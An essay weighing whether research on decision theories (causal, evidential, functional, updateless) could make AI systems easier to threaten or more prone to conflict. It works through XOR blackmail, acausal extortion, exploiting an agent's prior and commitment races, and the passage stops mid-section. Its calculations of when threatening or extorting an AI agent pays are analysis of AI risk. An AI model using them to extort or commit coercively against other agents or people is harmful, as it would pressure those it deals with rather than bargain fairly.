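# Whether Decision Theory Research Can Increase AI Risk

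## The decision theories in question and the claim that studying them is dangerous

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed it mostly with human choosers in mind. Since 2009, a small group of AI safety researchers has worked on a branch of it for computer programs that others can copy, inspect or predict. Most of them hoped the work would make advanced AI safer, but some now think parts of it could make AI more dangerous, by producing systems that are easier to threaten or that commit too early to demands they cannot later drop. Judging whether a better decision theory could have this effect requires some knowledge of the theories and of what "better" means in them.

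### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

The modern dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed the agent's choice, filled box B accordingly, and gone away. She put the $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only box B, and otherwise left it empty.

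An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

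An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would lead it to expect the best outcome if it learned that it had chosen that act. If it learns that it took only box B, the million is there with probability 99%, so it should expect $990,000. If it learns that it took both boxes, it should expect $11,000, from a 1% chance of the million plus a certain $1,000. The agent therefore takes only box B, and with these prizes it would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05%.

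Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor has simply arranged to reward irrational people, and that a rational agent makes the best of the poor hand it gets. They can also point to a case in which EDT looks foolish. Suppose that a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading an EDT agent gives up smoking, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. It loses a pleasure and gains no protection at all. (Some EDT theorists dispute that reading.)

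### Identical programs

The case that matters most for software is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. The copies are in separate rooms, receive the same inputs, and must each cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

A CDT agent defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other copy does. Its copy defects for the same reason, and each receives $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that its copy will cooperate too. The programs are identical, so both copies always make the same choice. The EDT agent's reasoning is the simplest example of acausal reasoning, in which an agent considers how its decision correlates with the decisions of agents it cannot causally affect, or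 how those agents predict its decision.

Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends cooperation, but for a different reason. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere, and it picks the output that gives the best results across all the places where the computation runs. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world that are both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one knows what the other will show. An agent's choice is linked in the same way to its copy's choice and to the prediction of a predictor that models the agent accurately, but not to a lesion, which computes nothing. An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, cooperates with its copy, and smokes.

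A drawback of functional decision theory is that it relies on an odd kind of hypothetical. To compare its options, the agent must imagine a fixed mathematical function giving an output that may be logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, objected in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so without further rules the hypothetical could support any choice.

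Schwarz also questioned the claim that FDT agents do better, since that depends on their environment, on what they care about and on how one measures success. If someone sets out to punish FDT agents, an engineer would be wise to build something else. And an engineer who wants an agent that cooperates with its twin could build a CDT agent that cares about the twin. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best on every problem. They claim that FDT does better on what they call fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves and not on how it decides. An AI with strategic opponents may well face unfair problems, so a proof that a theory is "better" in this sense does not settle whether a system that uses it is safer.

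### Choosing a policy before the facts are in

CDT and EDT agents both take their observations as given and then look for the best act. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) instead follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations, even after it has made them. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might have.

The standard illustration comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being and an excellent predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has come up tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

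Paying now gains the agent nothing, since the coin will not be tossed again and Nesov stipulates that the offer will never recur. CDT and EDT agents therefore keep their money. Before the toss, though, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing was worth zero. A UDT agent pays because it still ranks the policies by these values, even though it knows the coin landed tails.

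The calculation depends on the agent's prior, meaning what it believed beforehand. A reader of Nesov's post invented a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. Let q be the prior chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so refusing becomes the better policy once q exceeds about one third. One commenter replied that the problem stipulates Omega, so No-mega hardly counts. That is fair for a puzzle, but no one stipulates the prior of an AI that has to act in the world. A UDT agent with a bad prior keeps acting on it even after seeing evidence against it.

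FDT and UDT overlap heavily. Yudkowsky and Soares name Wei Dai, the computer engineer who originated UDT, among the people who explored similar ideas before them, and in their preferred formal version of FDT the agent compares whole policies instead of single acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates the original definition of FDT into two ingredients, updatelessness and an alternative notion of causality. Paying in counterfactual mugging depends on updatelessness. Cooperation between copies needs only the alternative notion of causality, or the correlations that an EDT agent already takes into account. Anyone judging a piece of research should check which ingredient it concerns, because the objections differ. Worries about AI systems cooperating with their own copies don't apply to updatelessness, for example, and EDT isn't open to the worry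 about rigid policies.

### Many commitments at once

A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices, including a change to one's goals or decision theory. People make commitments when they expect to be tempted later. In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in exchange for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A traveller who follows CDT knows that they will have no reason to pay once they are safe in the city, so they cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. They would sign a binding contract if one were available.

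A UDT or FDT agent doesn't need a contract to act as if it had made a commitment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the UDT agent as doing "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". An ordinary commitment covers one situation that somebody foresaw. Adopting UDT is like signing, all at once, every contract that would have looked worthwhile under the agent's prior, including contracts about situations nobody has thought of and agents nobody has met.

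Choosing a policy instead of a single move has advantages even without beings like Omega. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a small card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability that the card is high. Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars, so when she holds a low card, she can avoid any loss by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer a high card whenever she doesn't show one. She then loses a dollar on every high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. A UDT agent in Alice's position keeps the low card hidden because it follows the policy with the lower average loss.

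Alice's silence helps her only if Bob expects it. Most commitments likewise help only if others can see or predict them, and they also have to be good commitments. A CDT agent that signs a foolish contract is stuck with just that contract, whereas a UDT agent whose prior misjudges the other agents it will meet repeats the mistake in every situation the prior covers. Nothing it later learns about those agents gives it a reason to reconsider its policy, unless the policy already provided for that discovery.

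### Why AI safety researchers took it up

Much of this work began on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March 2009 and Dai's first statement of UDT to 13 August. In that statement, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code and to one string of symbols that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose another string as output. Twins and predictors, which are exotic for people, are ordinary for a program that anyone can copy and run again.

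The link to safety was partly about self-modification. A CDT agent refuses to pay Omega after the coin toss but would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand, so it has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* treats this as a hazard, since an AI that rewrites itself may not turn out as its designers intended. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argued more broadly that aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests requires a better account of good decisions than CDT or EDT provides.

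Advocates differed widely on what the work was supposed to achieve. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the arguments for the wider programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. The modest argument is that the research teaches something useful about AI safety, though it may not be the most important work to do. The ambitious arguments hold that nobody can align advanced AI without first becoming less confused about what an agent is, or without a theory precise enough to build a safe agent or to predict how an arbitrary one will behave. Rice and Manheim place Dai in the modest camp because he held that decision theory helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures in AI. The difference matters when weighing risks, because a small chance of serious harm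 can outweigh an incidental benefit much more easily than an indispensable one.

### What UDT leaves open

Dai has since become less confident in UDT. His 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists the major problems he had been trying to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory.

- Values that refer to oneself. People seem to care about what happens to them in particular, but a UDT agent's goals range over whole worlds and leave no room for "me". Such values are also unstable under reflection.
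- Commitment races, in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. The problem extends into logical time, the order in which an agent works facts out by thinking. The obvious remedy is to be updateless about logical facts as well, and it is unclear how to make that work.
- Reasoning from the fact of one's own existence. Under UDT, rival methods for this turn into differences of preference. Dai asks whether that is right and where the preferences would come from.
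- Mixed populations, in which a few CDT agents hide among many UDT agents and do better than they do.
- Game theory, which is generally more confusing among UDT agents than among CDT agents.
- Human beings, who cannot read their own source code and so cannot work out their correlations with others in the way that UDT assumes.
- The correct meaning of "if my algorithm gave this output", and whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions.

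Suppose a mixed population has two UDT agents and one CDT agent. Two of the three are paired at random, with the payoffs from the twin case, and no agent knows which kind the others are. If the UDT agents cooperate, each one meets the other in half of its pairings and averages $500,000, compared with $1,000 if all three agents defected. The CDT agent always meets a cooperator, so it gets $1,001,000. If it converted to UDT, all three would cooperate and it would get $1,000,000, so it has no reason to convert. This counts against the idea that every clever agent would want to become updateless.

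One commenter didn't see this as a serious problem, because an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe it is like them. Another, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, agreed that the problems were open but thought recent progress suggested that the intuition behind UDT was sound. Dai replied that most of the problems were still "wide open".

### What the danger claim asserts

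People who discuss the danger of this research often fail to distinguish three things: a flawed decision theory in an AI, research that makes such a flaw more likely, and publication that spreads it. Each needs its own evidence. For example, a proof that a certain kind of updateless agent gives in to a certain kind of threat would not show that the research makes AIs more likely to have this flaw, or that publishing the proof would spread it.

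If an AI that people actually run would give in, that flaw belongs to the AI, and the theorem did not create it. CDT agents defected against their twins before anyone wrote the case down, and writing it down gave designers a chance to notice. To show that the research itself raises the risk, a critic has to describe what happens differently because someone did it. For example, a developer might adopt the updateless design because the rest of the theory looks attractive, or the proof might supply the missing step in a threat that nobody could otherwise have made. Whether to publish is a separate question, since the same proof could be kept private, sent to six colleagues who build safeguards, or posted on a public forum where designers, would-be extortionists and companies that collect text to train AI can all find it. A critic therefore needs to argue separately that the flaw exists, that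 the research raises the risk, and that the research should be kept secret.

People who consider this research dangerous describe three ways it could lead to harm. The first is acausal extortion, a supposed threat by an agent with no causal contact with its target. The threat works only if the target reasons about it and gives in, so an agent that reasons acausally might be vulnerable. The notorious example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. The second is that agents could make harmful commitments. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) warns that agents who commit too soon can bring about disastrous outcomes, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, accepts that credible commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands.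 CLR responds with more research, focused on cooperative commitments such as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. The third is the information hazard, a risk that spreading true information will cause harm. *Acausal safety: fund a team to do research and interventions*, a grant proposal on the funding platform Manifund, includes among its possible projects a way to keep well-intentioned AI systems from learning or revealing harmful information about acausal interactions.

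Sceptics answer that these stories are speculative and that research would make little difference even if they were true. Schwarz remarks that situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise in a world like ours. Sceptics also say that an AI capable of acausal bargaining could work out the theory for itself, so human silence would delay little. Meanwhile, they argue, the fear of dangerous ideas drives people away from work that could expose flaws early. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Indirect decision theory* that people can delegate the understanding of decision theory to AI. Dai partly agrees. In *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), he doubts that human researchers will settle decision theory in the foreseeable future, and concludes that a potentially superintelligent AI must be able to find and fix decision-theoretic flaws in itself. A commenter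 asked how anyone could trust an AI to do that if nobody can check the result for flaws. Dai had no method of checking, because there is no formal definition of such a flaw. He hoped that an AI would need only a roughly correct way of doing philosophy to correct its remaining mistakes.

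## Checking whether a decision theory makes an agent easier to exploit or threaten

How exploitable an agent is depends on who is trying to exploit it. A workable test is to specify the adversary, what it wants and what it knows about the agent, then calculate the agent's average loss under each decision theory. An adversary that knows only that an agent follows UDT can do much less than one that has also read the agent's prior or can run a copy of its program.

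People disagree about when to start counting an agent's losses from blackmail. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in that position again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse, and counting from the moment the demand arrives, a CDT agent who pays does far better than an FDT agent who refuses. Defenders of FDT start earlier and include the times blackmailers left the FDT agent alone. Schwarz accepts that an engineer choosing a decision rule for an agent's whole lifetime would count this way too. The calculations below do the same, since a designer has to settle how an AI makes decisions before knowing which adversaries it will meet.

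### A letter that brings good news

Some adversaries do no harm themselves and make their money by delivering news. The standard example is XOR blackmail, which Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, consider fatal to EDT. ("XOR" is a logician's term for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The adversary is a greedy but honest predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true and how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

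- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule, so she knows it when she decides.

Suppose that 1% of such houses have termites. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound. She pays $1,000 in 99% of cases, or $990 on average, and termites cost her another $10,000 on average. A homeowner who would refuse gets the letter only when her house has termites. She never pays, and termites cost her the same $10,000 on average. The policy of paying therefore costs $990 more on average and prevents no infestations.

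A homeowner who follows EDT still pays. After receiving the letter, she reasons that if she pays, the house must be free of termites, and if she refuses, it must have them. Losing $1,000 is much better news than losing $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because nothing it does now can affect the termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because it recognises that its policy affects when the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

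The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose it misjudges the homeowner 1% of the time, whether or not the house has termites. An EDT agent that receives the letter then puts the chance of termites at about 0.01% if it pays and 50% if it refuses. With these stakes, it still pays as long as the predictor is right more than about 51.3% of the time.

EDT's usual defence fails in XOR blackmail. In cases like the smoking lesion, EDT theorists can argue that an agent who already knows its own inclinations learns nothing more about the lesion from its act. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in XOR blackmail an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly. An EDT agent that chose its policy before any letter came would refuse, because its choice would then give it no evidence about termites. The weakness comes from combining evidential reasoning with updating on the letter, and a designer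 could remove it by changing either one.

Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" in *termite dilemma* because the predictor didn't put the termites there. The distinction matters because a designer who trained an agent to refuse threats might find that it still paid for good news.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, trace the general complaint to David Lewis, who objected in 1981 that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". They think Lewis was right about EDT but picked the wrong example, Newcomb's problem, where FDT agents make the same choice as EDT agents. XOR blackmail is a better example because FDT and CDT agents both refuse to pay.

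CDT agents are also vulnerable to an adversary that can predict their movements. In a case that Soares and Levinstein take from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death has predicted whether the agent will go to Damascus or Aleppo and will come for it there tomorrow. The agent values survival at $1,000. For $1 it can buy a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, to choose the city. The coin would give it an even chance of survival, and without it the agent is certain to die. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice. It therefore values at least one of the cities at $500 or more and the coin at only $499, so it declines the coin and dies. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that some other version of CDT might buy the coin.

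### Ordinary threats

In an ordinary threat, the threatener would cause the harm itself. Suppose that if the target concedes to a demand, the target loses 40 and the threatener gains 40. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the target loses 100 while the threatener loses 10. If the target concedes with probability c, the threatener's expected gain is 40c − 10(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 20%.

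An agent that takes the threat as given concedes, because it would lose 40 by conceding and 100 by refusing. Both CDT and EDT agents do this in a one-off encounter, so any threatener who knows their decision theory has a reason to threaten them. An FDT or UDT agent compares policies. If threateners choose their targets by predicting the response, an agent with a policy of conceding loses 40 each time it meets a threatener, while an agent with a policy of refusing loses nothing because no one threatens it.

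CDT and EDT agents can get the same protection in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such agents would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni doubts that agents following acausal theories will end up with more resources, partly because CDT agents can commit to resisting exploitation they foresee. Schwarz would give a CDT agent a desire for revenge, so that it would rather harm both itself and a blackmailer than submit. FDT adds protection against threats that neither the agent nor its designer foresaw.

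Refusing can be expensive if threateners make mistakes. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish a secret unless the target pays her $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. An agent that always refuses then loses $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for one that always pays, so an FDT agent refuses. At an error rate of 0.11% refusing would cost $1,100, and an FDT agent would pay. (Their paper prints the second rate as 0.011%, apparently a slip.)

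Some threateners may not adapt to their targets. In the earlier example, a target loses 40 by conceding to a threat and 100 by defying it. Suppose that a share r of potential threateners would threaten anybody, while the rest threaten only targets that would concede. A target that always refuses faces threats only from the first group and loses an average of 100r per potential threatener, while a target that always concedes faces threats from all of them and loses 40 each time. Refusing is therefore better only if r is below 40%.

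A target can do slightly better than refusing every time. In *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin proposes that the target concede at random, just rarely enough that making threats doesn't benefit the threatener. He borrows the idea from a strategy for the Ultimatum Game, in which two players must agree on how to split some money. Here the target would concede just under 20% of the time. Adaptive threateners would still stay away, and the target would lose about 88 on average to each unconditional threat instead of 100 (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 100). The break-even share of unconditional threateners rises from 40% to about 45%. But the target must know the threatener's payoffs to calculate how often it can safely concede. Samin advises a target that doesn't know them to simply refuse.

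The target also has to know what counts as a threat. One commenter warned that people who lived by Samin's rule might ignore demands like "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". Repossession gets the bank its money back, so the bank still has a reason to repossess if the borrower refuses to pay. In the calculation above, the demand is a threat because the threatener would lose 10 by carrying it out. An agent that wrongly believes the other side would lose by following through will refuse demands it should meet.

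Samin's readers disagreed about how serious a problem unconditional threateners would be. One pointed out that drivers swerve to avoid a boulder because it doesn't respond to incentives, so threateners have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Another thought companies already do this when they leave complaints to customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate. Samin replied that UDT and FDT agents swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that someone created to influence them. That policy deters people from making boulders only if the agent can tell the two kinds apart and the makers expect it to.

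A commenter from CLR argued that targets and threateners face the same problem. If the other side will adapt, a target gains by always refusing and a threatener gains by always threatening. With the payoffs above, a threatener that always threatens profits if more than 20% of its targets concede. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about agents that commit to fair terms and expect everyone else to adjust. To avoid exploitation, such an agent ignores the other side's policy, so it can't be confident that the other side won't do the same. The CLR commenter thought that cooperation among targets might make a world without threats more likely, but that other factors might make it less likely.

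A better decision theory can't remove this problem entirely. In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, one researcher gave the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Any sane agent swerves if its opponent is a rock with "straight" written on it. Against its own twin, the same agent could expect only a fair outcome, such as a coin toss to decide who swerves. So the rock does better against the agent than the agent's twin would.

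### Paying on an outdated prior

The trait that lets a UDT agent resist threats also makes it vulnerable if its prior was bad. In counterfactual mugging, the payment is $100 and the prize is $10,000. If q is the prior probability of the favourable outcome, paying is the better policy when $10,000 × q is more than $100 × (1 − q), which is true when q is above 1/101, or about 0.99%.

Nothing the agent learns later changes this comparison, provided that the prize depended on what it would do in exactly its present situation, with the same evidence. The agent would still pay even if it learned that the coin had tails on both sides, which meant it could never have won.

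An adversary that knows the agent's prior can look for mistakes of this kind. Suppose the prior gives a 5% chance that there is a benefactor who gives $10,000 to any agent that would hand $100 to a stranger on learning that the benefactor doesn't exist. The benefactor doesn't exist, and the agent has seen overwhelming evidence of this. But by its prior, the policy of paying is worth 0.05 × $10,000 − 0.95 × $100 = $405, so when the adversary poses as the stranger, the agent hands over $100. A CDT or EDT agent would have updated on the evidence and kept its money.

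The adversary can return with a new story for every such mistake in the prior, and bigger imaginary prizes let it exploit smaller mistakes. With a prize of $1,000,000, a prior probability of just over 0.01% is enough. The adversary can only exploit mistakes that are already there, because telling the agent a story doesn't change its prior. A prior that gave equal weight to a benefactor who rewards refusal, like No-mega, would also defeat the scheme.

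Schwarz describes a case in which an FDT agent ends up much worse off without any adversary. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So if he follows FDT, he has children, even though he already exists.

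Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on a formal account of updatelessness, argued in 2024 that the trade-off between the strategic benefits of updatelessness and learning from experience is basic, not a defect of particular designs. Learning helps an agent respond well to the world, but when others know that its choice depends on a piece of information, they can exploit that dependence. In chicken, a driver who watches the opponent and swerves when necessary never crashes, but an opponent who knows this can drive straight on and win every time. A driver who ignores the opponent is harder to intimidate but will sometimes crash. A driver can't avoid the trade-off just by not looking, because thinking about what the opponent is likely to do is also a way of learning about the opponent.

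Soto argues that an agent can't solve this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on. That decision would also depend on what the agent had learned, so others could exploit it too. If it didn't depend on that, the agent would be updateless again.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can plan to use what it learns. But it must decide in advance, based only on its prior, which discoveries may influence which choices, so agents with different priors will decide differently. Another commenter proposed a compromise in which agents update on their own calculations but not on what they observe. Soto doubted that all other agents would give up the apparent advantage of also ignoring their calculations.

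It is easier to show that an agent with a bad prior can be exploited than to prevent it. A designer could try to fix only a few policies in advance, such as refusing threats, and let the agent update on everything else. But Soto's argument implies that the designer can't choose those policies by a general rule that is independent of the agent's beliefs.

### A few CDT agents among many UDT agents

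An agent can have accurate beliefs, receive no threats, and still do worse than others, as UDT agents do in Dai's mixed population. How much worse they do depends on how common the hidden CDT agents are. Suppose a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Let x be the share of CDT agents in the population. A UDT agent that cooperates gets 3 from other UDT agents and nothing from CDT agents, so it averages 3(1 − x). A CDT agent always defects and averages 5(1 − x) + x. If the UDT agents all defected, everyone would get 1, so UDT agents do better by cooperating as long as CDT agents make up less than two thirds of the population.

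| Share of CDT agents | Average for a UDT agent | Average for a CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 65% | 1.05 | 2.40 |

The CDT agents score higher than the UDT agents in every row. If agents multiplied in proportion to their scores, the share of CDT agents would grow until it passed two thirds. The UDT agents would then stop cooperating, and everyone would get 1.

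Whether the UDT agents have made a mistake depends on how many agents the choice of theory applies to. When CDT agents are rare, a single UDT agent that switched to CDT would gain almost 2 per game, but if all the UDT agents switched, each would lose almost 2. A developer building one agent for this population would therefore prefer CDT, while a developer who had built most of the population would prefer UDT.

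Yudkowsky's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament* (2016) discusses a version with one CDT agent and 99 agents that follow a logical decision theory, a family that includes UDT and FDT. If every agent plays every other once with the payoffs above, the CDT agent scores 495 and each of the others scores 294. Yudkowsky argues that CDT deserves no credit for this, because an agent with a slightly different logical theory, which did not see its choice as linked to those of the other 99, would also defect and do just as well. He also considers the tournament unfair because the CDT agent, unlike the others, has no opponents that mirror its choices.

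Yudkowsky concedes, however, that an example of this type seems to refute, at least technically, the general claim that logical agents do better on a strictly larger class of fair problems. He also grants that the tournament seems natural or realistic in some sense. One reader couldn't see how the logical agents were losing at all, since they would score far less if they defected. The reader is right about the agents as a group, but the point is less reassuring for a lone agent considering whether to join them.

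Yudkowsky's variant agent also shows that the UDT agents are vulnerable because they cannot recognise an outsider, which loses them points. A reliable way to inspect each other's programs would let them cooperate among themselves and defect against the CDT agent. DiGiovanni points out that CDT agents could use such inspection too. If a CDT agent can submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and the other side can read it, cooperation has an ordinary causal benefit.

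### Threats from agents with no causal contact

Acausal extortion raises the same questions as an ordinary threat. It works only if the threatener can predict the target in enough detail to know whether it would give in, the threatener has a motive to carry out the threat, and the target would give in.

A threatener has little motive to punish a target that has already acted, because punishment uses up resources without changing anything, so a threatener that follows CDT would not punish anyone. Yudkowsky called this lack of motive the most blatant obstacle to Roko's basilisk in a 2014 statement, which the LessWrong writer Raemon quotes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the theories that let agents cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma also weaken this objection. A threatener that follows such a theory might punish because of how its policy bears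 on the target's earlier decision. Research on acausal reasoning can therefore help potential threateners as well as potential targets.

Yudkowsky's other main point was that a threatener would much prefer to bluff, since carrying out a punishment takes resources. The target has a reason to give in only if it can rule out a bluff, which requires very detailed knowledge of the threatener. Yudkowsky thought that "literally nobody on Earth" could make themselves vulnerable to such blackmail, even on purpose.

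One of Raemon's readers asked why the target would need to be so sure, since following through might be worthwhile if it made compliance even slightly more likely. It might be, if the threatener gained more from the extra compliance than it lost by carrying out the punishment. But a target that ignores the threat doesn't become more likely to comply. A threatener that can predict the target well enough to extort it can also predict a refusal, so it has nothing to gain from the threat. An agent that examines each supposed threat and gives in to the most convincing ones creates a motive to threaten it that wasn't there before.

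A CDT agent ignores acausal threats because its actions can't affect a being with which it has no causal contact. (This doesn't hold if it suspects that it is a simulation run by the threatener, since the two would then be in causal contact.) An EDT agent is more exposed because, as in XOR blackmail, giving in would be good news about what the threatener will do. A UDT agent may see the same connection and still refuse, provided it has a prior that threateners choose their targets according to the targets' policies. If it has a prior that most threateners would punish it even if its policy were to refuse, it may concede.

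Humans have strong reasons not to worry. Raemon argues that someone who vaguely imagines a future AI is far from modelling it in enough detail to make a specific deal with it. Raemon also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who expects that dealings between distant civilisations, if they happen at all, would involve many parties and shared norms. On that view, a lone extortionist with a single victim is unlikely. Raemon advises people distressed by the idea of such extortion to stop trying to settle it by thinking harder.

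It is less clear that acausal extortion would fail between AI systems. One commenter agreed that it probably doesn't work between humans and AIs but was "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AI exists. Such systems might be able to predict each other in detail, in which case the limits on human knowledge would no longer protect anyone. The outcome would then depend on the policies of the threateners and the targets, and the CLR commenter's point about ordinary threats would apply here too, since refusal deters only threateners that take it into account. Nobody has evidence about what share of distant agents would do so.

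### Which research results would make agents more or less exploitable

To assess a research result, one can ask which numbers in these calculations it would change, and for whom. If a developer adopted a design that evaluates each act by the news it brings, after updating on a message from an interested party, the resulting agent would be easier to exploit. A method for fixing an agent's prior early and holding the agent to it would have the same effect, unless something prevented adversaries from finding the errors in that prior. A technique that let threateners commit themselves convincingly would also make matters worse, because it could raise the share of unconditional threateners so far that refusing is no longer the better choice.

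Details about a particular system can be more useful to an adversary than general theory. EDT agents are widely known to pay in XOR blackmail, but this helps a would-be extortionist very little without an EDT agent to write to. If a threatener with the payoffs above learned that a certain deployed system gives in to 35% of threats, they would know that threatening it is profitable.

Other results would make agents harder to exploit. A proof that a design loses money in some case helps if it reaches designers before they build the system, particularly if it shows which feature to change, such as the timing of the choice in XOR blackmail. Agents that refuse threats would benefit from methods for estimating a threatener's payoffs and for distinguishing ordinary demands from threats that the threatener would lose by carrying out. Reliable inspection of other agents' programs would address Dai's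 mixed-population problem. Work on surrogate goals aims instead to make the threats that still occur less harmful.

Better prediction of an AI's behaviour can make it either more or less vulnerable to threats. In mechanical blackmail, if the blackmailer's error rate fell from 0.09% to 0.009%, she would start the program by mistake less often, and the average loss of an agent that refuses would fall from $900 to $90. An agent that pays would still lose $1,000 each time, and the blackmailer could threaten it with less risk to herself. Making an AI more predictable is therefore safer if it already refuses threats, and a developer who doesn't know how it responds would do well to find out first.

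## Checking whether work on commitment makes conflict more likely

An agent can use a binding commitment in an ordinary negotiation as well as in a threat. Suppose two parties must divide a resource, and one binds itself to demand more than half. The other then has a reason to give way. But if both bind themselves, neither can give way, and they fight over something that both would rather have shared. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that rational agents could end up in this situation because each gains by committing first. If he is right, research that helps AI systems bind themselves could make them more likely to fight.

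### Why agents would hurry to commit

The argument concerns consequentialists, a word Kokotajlo uses narrowly for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. A person might refuse an extortionist because the extortionist had no right to make the demand, but a consequentialist in this sense considers only what will happen if it refuses. CDT and EDT agents both fit the description.

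A consequentialist agent will threaten another agent whenever it expects the target to give in without retaliating. It will also yield to a credible threat, as will any agent that takes threats as given. Concern for reputation usually limits both tendencies. For example, a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if doing so would invite much more bullying. But reputation offers little protection when one encounter matters more than all the later ones combined.

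When two consequentialists meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. Repeated dealings don't necessarily remove this advantage. According to the folk theorem in game theory, almost any division can last in a repeated game if each player expects punishment for departing from it. A player who convincingly commits to punishing every division except its favourite may therefore get that division every time.

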